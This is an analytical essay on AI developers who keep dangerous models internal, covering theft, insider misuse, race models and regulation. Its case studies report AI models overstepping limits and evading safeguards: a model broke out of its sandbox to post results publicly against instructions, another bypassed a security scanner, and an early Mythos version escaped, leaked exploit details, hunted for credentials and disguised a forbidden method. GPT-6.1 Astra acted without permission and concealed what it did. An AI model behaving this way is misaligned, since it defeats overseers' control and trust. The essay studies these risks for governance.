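# Dangerous AI capabilities developed but not released: how far developers go under pressure, and how it can be detected and governed

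## What counts as developing a dangerous capability without deploying it

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. The company suspended the internal work on Astra that lacked newly required security controls, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra Model Raises Autonomous Cyberattack Concerns*, and kept testing the model in-house.

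A model like Astra is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model. Companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. The public gets access to a model weeks or months after it first works, and some models are never released. Before any release, the developer can test the model, train it further and use it in its own business.

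A developer may discover that its model has a dangerous capability, one that could enable severe harm, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws or helping to make biological weapons. The leading developers have each published a safety framework, a policy that sets levels of dangerous capability in advance (capability thresholds) and ties safeguards to them. OpenAI's highest level is Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that a model reaches this level in cybersecurity if, given the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws and work out attacks on many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet this description.

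An unreleased model is one to which the public has no access, though a few chosen partners may have it. Putting a model to work only within the company is internal use, or internal deployment, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, draw the line wider and include in-house versions of released models that have more capability, more access or fewer safety filters. For anyone who has to investigate a company, theirs is the better line. A developer could truthfully report that it has no unreleased flagship while its staff work every day with a stripped version of the product on sale. (Statutes define deployment in their own ways.)

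### From pretraining to release

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, teaches a model to predict text and code. The resulting model has not been trained to refuse anything. The few people with access to it are the teams that run the training and anyone else who can reach the storage where those teams save intermediate copies, called checkpoints. Its main protection is computer security. When OpenAI launched Astra, it listed checkpoint encryption and stricter isolation among the steps it had taken to secure the development of this and similar models, which suggests that earlier checkpoints lacked these protections or had weaker ones.

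The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the developer rewards the model for completing tasks. Many of these tasks involve running programs, so the model now has tools and can take actions. Few more people get access to the model at this stage, and a sandbox (a closed computing environment) separates it from outside systems. Refusal training also happens in the later stages, so a checkpoint from the middle of RL may be highly skilled and still refuse nothing. Stix and colleagues note that a company can put a system to use at any point during this safety work, or before it begins.

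Developers also make versions of their models that they do not intend to release. A helpful-only model complies with every request, including harmful ones, so that refusals do not hide its capabilities from testers. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of internal models, lists several other kinds, including "model organisms", which researchers train to misbehave, for instance by cheating on tasks or concealing abilities, so that they can study the misbehaviour. Other versions get extra training on, say, biological data, to show the most that somebody could bring out of the model after release. Safety staff are the usual users, but not the only ones. According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic used a helpful-only snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it withheld from general release, in a trial of how much AI helps people with virology protocols. A company may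 never test such versions against its own thresholds, because it has no plan to release them.

A developer may also put the model to ordinary internal use. Access might extend to the whole company, perhaps including contractors, or only to selected teams or a handful of leaders. Stix and colleagues add that other AI systems can be users too. Outsiders usually cannot find out who has access at a given company. The model itself also gains access to source code, training infrastructure and security systems that a customer's copy would not have. Stix and colleagues think safeguards are likely to be weaker than in the public product, because safeguards often reduce capability and a company has less reputation to lose with its own staff, but they say that no public evidence settles the question. The Future of Life Institute's survey of developers, *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), allows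 for outside safety tests that finish either before or after broad internal deployment.

We know a little more about how long this period lasts. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for about six weeks before announcing it. For GPT-5, Delaney and colleagues can give only a minimum of three weeks, which is how long METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had access before launch.

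Developers give some models to selected partners before, or instead of, releasing them to the public. OpenAI offers vetted security professionals GPT-5.4 Cyber, a version with added hacking skill and fewer restrictions. Control therefore depends partly on how well other organisations protect their accounts. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts reports that an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026, on the day Anthropic opened its partner programme.

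Anyone can use a publicly released model, but public release also has the most protections: refusal training, content filters, terms of use, and outside researchers who try to break these safeguards. At earlier stages, a model has fewer users and fewer protections, but it may already have much the same abilities.

### Three kinds of conduct that "pursue" runs together

A company can pursue a dangerous capability by deliberately training for it. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4 Cyber, which was "purposely fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities" (quoted in *Closing the AI Security Gap*). The aim was defence, and the aim of tuning a test version on biology is to learn the worst case, but a good aim does not change what the resulting model can do. Evidence of deliberate training is in the training records: datasets that staff chose for their subject, RL tasks that reward a working exploit,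 the compute budget, and the written brief for the run. A product's name is not reliable evidence. GPT-5.5 Cyber followed three weeks after GPT-5.4 Cyber, but OpenAI trained it mainly to be more permissive and did not intend to add much hacking skill beyond that of GPT-5.5, so it counts as removing a safeguard rather than deliberate capability training.

"Developing" can also mean continuing to train a model after a dangerous capability has emerged from general progress. A model that gets better at writing programs may also get better at breaking them, even if nobody intended it. OpenAI's August announcement reports advances in "agentic coding and cybersecurity" together ("agentic" means that the model works through long tasks by itself). That is consistent with a by-product, but it would fit deliberate cyber training just as well, and only the records could show which it was. To show continued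 training, an investigator needs to compare dated results of dangerous-capability tests on successive checkpoints with the log of training compute, looking for training that continued after a worrying result had reached someone with the authority to stop it. In Astra's case, OpenAI itself dated its conclusion, writing on 7 August that it had reached it "last night".

Keeping and using a model that the company knows to be dangerous counts even without further training. The evidence is the test result, the list of accounts that still had access afterwards, the usage logs and the approval under which work continued. Astra in August 2026 is an example, although OpenAI stopped the work that lacked the new controls. Storing such a model also counts. Fortune (2026) reports that another unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not publicly named, played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging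 Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Unless OpenAI also erased the weights, they could still be stolen.

Knowledge is the weak point here because it depends on someone having tested the model. A developer will have no record of knowing what a version could do if it never tested that version, or tested it with poor elicitation. Elicitation means bringing out the most a model can do by prompting, tools or further training. Delaney and colleagues ask companies to explain any evidence they leave out of a risk report, because otherwise readers can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. An investigator can likewise expect a company to explain a missing test.

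### How an unreleased model can do harm

Theft is the simplest route. An intruder or a bribed employee copies the weights, runs them on other machines, trains away any refusals, and then uses the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The developer cannot recall the copy. METR notes in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a company can end the risks of public or internal use by stopping that use, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist. One essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, estimates that frontier developers' security is at roughly level 3 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND, enough to stop criminal gangs but not a capable state. Delaney and colleagues caution that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one and may be harder. If so, the extra danger comes entirely from how much more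 the stolen model can do.

An employee or contractor with access to a helpful-only version can misuse it without stealing it, by asking for help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, getting a full answer and acting on it elsewhere. Whether that happens depends on how much the model adds to the person's own skill, whether anyone with access wants to cause harm, and how well access controls and logs constrain them. Delaney and colleagues call these factors means, motive and opportunity. They also cite Anthropic's admission, in a February 2026 risk report, that defending against sophisticated insiders required more security than it had yet achieved. Stix and colleagues worry more about company leaders. In their hypothetical, an executive and a few trusted researchers have sole use of the most capable system and use it, perhaps gradually, to gain political power.

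The model can also do harm without anyone intending it. When it meets a barrier during a task, it can keep trying its tools until it finds a way through, where an older model would have stopped. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this in an internal model built for very long tasks. The model was told to report the results of a benchmark run only on the company's chat system, but the benchmark's own documents told participants to post them publicly. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results publicly. The only harm was that a good idea reached competitors. Such behaviour can do more harm when the model has more hacking skill or a different target. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), for example, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face's systems.

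The benchmark episode does not show that the model had a secret plan. Researchers say a model is scheming when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. In another incident described in the same OpenAI post, the model bypassed a security scanner and openly told the user it was doing so. Its openness makes the incident rather weak evidence of scheming, though it is good evidence of dangerous persistence.

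Faster AI research is a different sort of danger because it injures nobody directly. A company uses its best internal model to write training code and run experiments, which yields a better model sooner, and the better model then takes over the work. Stix and colleagues give a rough calculation of the possible effect. Suppose the efficiency of AI algorithms grows by a factor *k* each year, so that after *t* years it is *k^t* times its starting value. They take *k* = 3 as the present pace, which means that a year from now the same performance will need a third of the computing power. If internal AI raised *k* to 9, what now takes a year of progress would take half a year, since 9^0.5 = 3.

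They call this a tripling of the rate, but strictly it is a doubling, because 9 is 3 squared. A true tripling would give a factor of 27 a year and fit a year of progress at the old pace into four months. Either way, the speed-up is an assumption. The argument about visibility does not depend on the number. Progress from better software need not show up in purchases of chips or in new data centres, and outsiders judge the state of the art by the models they can use. If a company also holds back its most useful research model to avoid helping competitors, which Delaney and colleagues think may become more common, outsiders will underestimate the state of the art even more. Theft, misuse and unauthorised action would then involve a stronger model than anyone outside had prepared for.

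### The argument that testing before release comes too late

METR argued in January 2025 that a powerful model can endanger people who never use it while it is still inside the company. It observed that many AI safety policies nevertheless focus their tests and security requirements on public release, following the approach used for cars, toys and medicines. That approach suits products whose danger falls mainly on customers and begins with the sale, but testing an AI model at release may come after the exposure it should have prevented. METR considers dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology a better comparison, because society requires strong security for them long before anyone markets a product.

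METR instead wants developers to act earlier in the process. It says developers should forecast what a model will be able to do before they train it, avoid training one that their safeguards cannot handle, and at the very least test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. They should also secure the weights they have before building more powerful models, and disclose how they make these decisions, with stronger protection for whistleblowers to keep the disclosures honest. METR would keep pre-release tests, which it considers probably necessary, and it concedes that secrecy about a model offers some protection against theft.

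This argument is hard to fault on timing, but it doesn't address how large the risks are, and METR's post cited no case in which an unreleased model had done damage. By August 2026 there was one, the breach at Hugging Face. By then, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also stated that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI's launch material for Astra lists an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use, which is close to what METR had asked for.

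Apollo Research, another evaluator, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* in April 2025. The report sets aside theft and ordinary insider misuse, which METR had put first, and concentrates on loss of control over AI systems and unseen concentrations of power. Apollo Research's summary of the report (2025) identifies three features of internal deployment: lower safeguards, privileged access for a few people or systems, and privileged uses of the model, above all for AI research. These features reinforce one another. The most valuable use is automating the work of the company's own researchers, which calls for wide permissions, and those permissions make an undetected failure serious.

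Apollo also expects the internal period to grow. A model that can replace scarce researchers may be worth more to a company used internally than sold, and in a race with one big winner the company has reason to keep it from its rivals. The record since then is mixed. Delaney and colleagues find that the internal-only period has generally shortened since GPT-4, and when Anthropic did hold back Mythos Preview, it cited the danger of the model's hacking ability, not competitive advantage. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that withholding models carries its own risk, because a large gap between internal and public models makes it more likely that AI outpaces society's ability to understand and react to it.

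### How far "few, known and supervised" holds

A developer can reply that its employees are identifiable, under contract and using logged sessions, so they are a much smaller hazard than the general public. This is right about casual misuse by strangers, which many of the safeguards on public products exist to prevent. The reply is also fair when the internal model is only slightly ahead of what anyone can already use, because a rogue employee then gains little from it.

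The best evidence for supervision is OpenAI's experience with its long-running model. OpenAI limited and monitored its use, so staff noticed failures that earlier tests had missed. They paused access and built new tests and a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. Even by the company's own account, though, supervision caught the public posting only after it had gone out. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. If the posting had contained a working exploit, the exploit would have been public for just as long.

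Delaney and colleagues want developers to tell regulators roughly how many people have each level of access, with a separate count for versions with reduced safety filters. Until a company gives those figures, there is only its word that few insiders have access. The company may also not know who its insiders really are, since foreign agents are hard to catch even with excellent vetting.

The reply doesn't address theft, because a thief would not be an authorized user. The number of users also hardly matters for the risk from the model's own actions, since a single session can be enough to cause harm. That risk depends on whether the sandbox and the monitor work, and Delaney and colleagues warn that this is much harder to argue once a model is better than people at software and security. A model at OpenAI's Critical level can, by definition, find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, including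 the sandbox it runs in.

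## Estimating how pressure changes a developer's choices

A developer that finds a dangerous capability in its own model can stop work on it, keep the model for internal use or release it. The appeal of each option depends heavily on what rival companies have or may soon have. Most formal work on this pressure treats AI development as a race and analyzes how much safety competitors will give up to win.

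### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins, so raising *s* slows a team by the same amount.

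The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, and only the winner's precautions affect these probabilities. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. With *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and with *e* = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, which is a small gain if capabilities range up to 10 and an overwhelming one if they range only up to 0.1.

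Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own. When teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, they all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/µ. It also loses ε/*n*, because disaster becomes more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*), which falls to zero once µ reaches *en*.

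If each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', it chooses a safety level of *s* = *x*/*k*, up to a maximum of 1, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1. The weakest teams therefore take the most risk. The chance of disaster is 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*k*) when µ is below *k*, and (*k*/µ)^*n*/(*n* + 1) otherwise.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the leader's margin Δ over the second team matters. The second team could overtake by cutting its safety to just under *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level, but its AI would then work with only that probability. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile if the leader's safety is Δ/*e* or lower, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when µ is below *e*. When µ is above *e*, the chance is that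 same expression plus (µ − *e*)^(*n* + 1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*).

Putting small numbers into these formulas gives the following chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity *e* | Maximum µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With two bitter rivals, the danger is 33% if each knows only its own capabilities and 42% if each also knows the other's. A leader who can see a close competitor cuts its precautions to stay ahead. A team that knows only its own strength takes more risk when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When the rivals are less hostile and skill matters less, open knowledge is safer than private knowledge (42% against 56%). The well-known finding that information is dangerous therefore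 holds fully only when the comparison is with complete ignorance, which is always the safest condition in this game but which no regulator could bring about.

Real people behave somewhat like these teams. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of players choose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose the unsafe move about as often when the maximum was 60% as when it was 90%. The best predictor of an unsafe move was whether the opponent had just made one, and players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead. This evidence is suggestive at best, because both predictions the researchers registered in advance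 failed, the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and the players were risking only their own winnings.

### When restraint is rational

Armstrong's teams move once and cannot agree to anything. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked when a company would do better by taking care and trusting others to do the same. Let *a* be its payoff if both companies are careful, *b* if it is careful alone, *c* if it is careless alone and *d* if both are careless. If it thinks the other will be careful with probability *p*, care is rational when

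*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Suppose *a* = 8, *b* = 0, *c* = 6 and *d* = 3. Being careful is then the better choice only if the company is more than 60% sure that its rival will be careful too. If something reduces the loss from being careful alone, so that *b* rises to 2, confidence of just over one third is enough. But if *c*, the payoff from cheating a careful rival, is 10, no amount of trust makes care rational unless someone changes the payoffs.

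Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and customers are the main reasons drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, since all three make companies pay for failures. They expect these incentives to be weaker in AI because customers can't judge how safe a system is, much of the harm falls on third parties, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company can pay. They warn that their analysis is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes a real advantage in being first, though companies that enter a market late often do better.

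Trust depends partly on what companies can see of each other. On this point, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the 2013 paper. In its model, two firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. A firm's capability advances at rate 1 at full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a slower, fixed rate *g*. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own capability raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at rate β.

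Whether firms race depends on the effective hazard, a single number summarising how dangerous racing is. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot keep to a safe pace, because each would gain by racing whatever the other did. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing by both is no longer an equilibrium in the main version of the game. Between these boundaries, either racing or a safe pace can persist. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, so two firms facing a hazard of 0.9 might race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects the other to do.

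Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide a capability for a time *L* between building and deploying it. A firm that secretly speeds up can gain a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival finds out, and in the middle range of hazard, firms can sustain a safe pace only if *L* is short enough. This is a direct argument against long, secret internal use. Firms can even gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by having an evaluator such as METR work inside the company, or by publishing measurements such as OpenAI's log-perplexity (a model's average error in predicting text).

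The two results differ because a team in a single-move race can use the knowledge only to adjust its own risk, while a team in a continuing race can also respond when a rival speeds up, and the threat of that response deters the rival. AI companies keep racing from one model to the next, so the 2026 version fits them better in this respect. But it assumes that everyone can observe where safe capability ends, which nobody in the industry can do.

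*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competitive pressure speeds up AI development. In its calibration, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on the share of computing power they spend on research would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost. The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, does not slow the race in the model because each lab still gains as much from speed as before.

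The ranking of these policies is more believable than the numbers. The 75% risk comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their computing power into research, then works out how strong the contest for leadership must be to explain that choice. But labs might also go fast because they believe the risk is far lower than 75%, in which case the contest explains less of their speed. When Gan tests a 25% risk, removing the contest first closes 69% of the gap between racing and coordination, compared with over 90% in the main case.

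### Stopping, holding and releasing

In all these games, a developer chooses how careful or how fast to be. Askell and colleagues count both abandoning a dangerous project and delaying a release as responsible development, and for their purposes treat responsibility as a yes-or-no matter. An investigator needs to distinguish abandonment from delay, since a company can delay a release for a year while training and using the model every day.

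The following figures are invented for illustration, and only their relative size matters. Suppose stopping is worth −5 to a developer, because the developer would lose its lead. Holding the model for internal use is worth 6, and releasing it is worth 16. The last two rows of the table use penalties just large enough to make the developer stop.

| Rule | Stop | Hold | Release | Developer's choice |
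|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 6 | 16 | Release |
| Cost of 12, at release only | −5 | 6 | 4 | Hold |
| Cost of 12, at training | −5 | −6 | 4 | Release, with safeguards paid for |
| Cost of 22, at training | −5 | −16 | −6 | Stop |
| Cost of 17, at training, for rivals too | 0 | −11 | −1 | Stop |

Once a release-only rule reduces the payoff from release by more than 10, the developer keeps the model in-house. Making the rule stricter has no further effect, because even an outright ban on release leaves the payoff at 6 for holding the model and −5 for stopping. From outside, the developer would appear to have given something up for safety, and it has, but it still has the dangerous model.

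Imposing the same cost at training removes the advantage of holding, because the developer has to pay for the safeguards either way and may as well earn the revenue from release. It stops only when the training-stage cost exceeds 21. If the rule also binds rivals, a developer no longer loses its lead by stopping and the threshold falls to 16, which is why Gan's finding about lone restraint matters in practice.

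A training-stage rule also has to be enforceable against a model that nobody outside the developer can see. Suppose a developer that hides its model loses the 12 only if the regulator finds out, with probability *q*. Holding the model in secret is worth 6 − 12*q* and an honest release is still worth 4, so the developer prefers to release only if *q* is above 1/6. A penalty for hiding, on top of the 12, would lower that threshold.

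In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) think it is reasonable to give internal use a positive value. Like Apollo Research, they expect companies to find automated AI research too valuable to forgo. They cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI was writing about 90% of the company's internal code. They also found that the frontier AI rules of 2025 concentrate on systems offered to outside users, so the second row of the table is more than hypothetical. However, no one has published figures from which to estimate the 6 or the 16, and the ratio will vary by company and model.

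### What the example leaves out

The need for revenue pushes developers towards release. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document US companies publish before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* says the company reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, about $2.7 billion a month. Anthropic had also agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it is available, which it expects in December. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic's revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. If this strain reduced the value of holding by 3, holding would be worth 3 and releasing 4, so the developer under the release-only rule would release after all.

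A developer can resist pressure from investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, double the earlier rate, and its cash at $131 billion. A company in that position can hold back one model for some time while it sells others. Investors may even make holding a model back more attractive. On thezvi's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use its AI to build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors in the filing that it will lose to rivals if this plan fails. The filing also makes clear that Anthropic will not slow down alone. So investor pressure weighs most heavily against stopping development, at least for longer than the temporary pauses some developers made in 2026.

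Staff can resist this pressure. Askell and colleagues point out that companies consist of people who care what their products do, and that assuming they care only about profit can become self-fulfilling. Employees are also the only people who routinely see an unreleased model. Fudenberg and Koh cite a July 2026 statement on pacing AI development with 1,386 signatories from frontier companies. But signing a statement is a much smaller personal sacrifice than resigning, and even a resignation may not stop the work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper on the race to human-level AI, reports that several safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024 because they thought it was putting release schedules ahead of safety.

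Reputation is a weaker check on internal use than on products, because customers can't punish what they don't know about. It matters most after a leak or an incident. Anthropic, at least, takes reputation seriously as a business matter. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company lists Amodei's reputation among the risks it discloses to investors.

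The effect of liability depends on who pays. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that an enormous catastrophe does not deter anyone from going first, because every player bears the loss whether or not it waits, so the loss cancels out of the decision. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a high hazard does deter firms, because a firm can lower the shared risk by slowing down. The two disagree about whether one company's restraint changes the odds of disaster or only who causes it. Damages that only the company at fault must pay would not cancel out in either case. But a company that can't pay for a large catastrophe has little financial reason to prefer it to an even larger one. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors of lawsuits over harm its models cause and conceded that its insurance might not be adequate.

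Governments can change the payoffs in both directions. A defence or intelligence agency might want a hacking model because its adversaries can't buy it, and its money would make holding the model more valuable. Anthropic's S-1 also lists the Pentagon among the company's risks, which shows that the relationship matters to the business but is little evidence of what the government wants to buy. Governments also block releases. *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions US export controls that delayed Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, and restrictions that kept OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from the public. The controls on Fable may have delayed internal use too, but they did not delay development.

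### Whether delaying release makes things worse

A rule that leads developers to keep models internal instead of releasing them may not make the public any safer. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on an AI Futures Project blog, makes the strongest case for this. It argues that when internal models build their own successors, the goals of a model capable of seizing power depend on the earlier model that did the research. If that earlier model was pursuing the wrong goals, or those of a few people, a safety test before public release comes too late. The later model might fake good behaviour in the test, outmanoeuvre the people trying to block it, or escape.

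The essay argues that delaying a release widens the gap between internal and public models, keeps the best AI in fewer hands, and prevents outside researchers from studying it or using it for safety work. Giving selected partners access would only partly solve these problems. The essay's example is Mythos Preview, which was still unreleased four months after Anthropic began using it internally. The essay recommends against delaying a release unless the developer also slows training and internal use.

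The most immediate objection to releasing a model is that attackers get it as well as defenders. The essay accepts that delay probably reduces this danger in the short term. Its judgement that Mythos posed little risk of global catastrophe also came before OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. In response to the objection, the essay argues that gradual releases let more defenders prepare, and that holding back fails badly if a large jump in public capability eventually comes anyway. This argument is stronger for hacking, where defenders can repair the flaws they find, than for biological weapons. The essay itself argues that biology favours the attacker, although refusals there do less to hinder legitimate defence.

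Release also helps competitors, who can use the model in their own research or train on its answers. This is plausibly the biggest downside of release, according to the essay. In Gan's model, however, labs slow to the coordinated pace if each publishes its research findings immediately, because none can then get ahead. But selling access to a model is very different from publishing how to build it, and Gan notes that real releases come late, leave some research private and reach foreign rivals.

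Much of the harm the essay describes comes from secrecy and from using the withheld model for AI research. A developer could reduce the secrecy by disclosing test results without releasing the model, as Fudenberg and Koh's analysis suggests, though this would not give more people access to the technology. It could also avoid using the model in its own research. The essay goes further and favours releasing a model before using it for AI research, at least once models can do nearly all of that research. If the model had Astra's hacking ability, the company would have to rely on refusals and filters to keep attackers from exploiting it, before the company itself had much experience of using the model.

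## Checking the record of models withheld from release

A developer's announcement that it is withholding a model covers only the release. To judge whether the developer also gave up the capability, an investigator needs to know who could still use the model, whether training continued, and what later happened to the model. Three models have public records detailed enough to compare on these points: GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI; Claude Mythos Preview; and GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI built to follow GPT-6 Astra.

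| Model | What the developer found | What it withheld | Who had access meanwhile | Training and internal use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, February 2019) | It could write convincing fake news | The full-size version | OpenAI; the public got smaller versions first | OpenAI went on to build GPT-3 | Full release in November 2019 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | It could find and exploit unknown flaws in major software | The whole model, from general release | Anthropic, eleven named partners and over 40 other organisations | Internal use began at least six weeks before the announcement | Still open only to selected companies in August 2026 |
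| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | It was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond its authority | A launch planned for October | OpenAI | OpenAI kept the base model for further RL | Launch cancelled; later GPT-6 models will use the same base |

### Why each company held back

The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that OpenAI at first withheld the largest version of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (individual weights), because it worried that people would use the model to produce false news stories. In May 2019 it began a "staged release", publishing larger and larger versions, and it released the full model in November. The feared harms had not appeared by then, but this doesn't show that the delay prevented them, because comparable models were already available. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release did little good because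 others could easily replicate the work, but she said it might set a useful precedent. For the next seven years, the industry mostly tested models, added safeguards and then released them instead.

Anthropic had a stronger reason to withhold Mythos Preview. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that Anthropic set no date for a general release and gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software. Eleven of them, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, worked directly with Anthropic in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair their software before attackers could get a similarly capable model.

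Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. So Anthropic did intend to sell access to the model, though not on the general market.

Anthropic also said it planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous model in its Opus line before making Mythos-class models broadly available. In August, MacRumors (2026) still described Mythos as limited to selected companies. For each later Mythos-class model, an investigator can check whether Anthropic first tried the promised safeguards on an Opus model and whether the released version has them.

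OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, because of how the model behaved. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that the model had failed to meet its safety and alignment standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authority and in telling users what it had done. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had improved in being less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this improvement against the risk that the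 model would keep doing things nobody had authorised.

Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which had reached Critical, the company's highest threshold, for hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened its protections against harmful use for that launch. OpenAI withheld the next model because it could not rely on that model to follow instructions. At OpenAI, at least, crossing a capability threshold determines which safeguards a release needs but does not necessarily prevent the release.

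### What continued inside the companies

Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, researchers asked an early version to try to break out of its sandbox and send a message to Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at the company. It used a multi-step exploit to reach the internet and emailed Bowman. Then, without being asked, it posted details of the exploit on public websites. The Decoder describes two other incidents from Anthropic's system card, the report on testing that accompanies a model. In one, the model searched running programs for login details to messaging services and the source code repository. In the other, it got an answer by a forbidden method and then tried to disguise how accurate the answer was.

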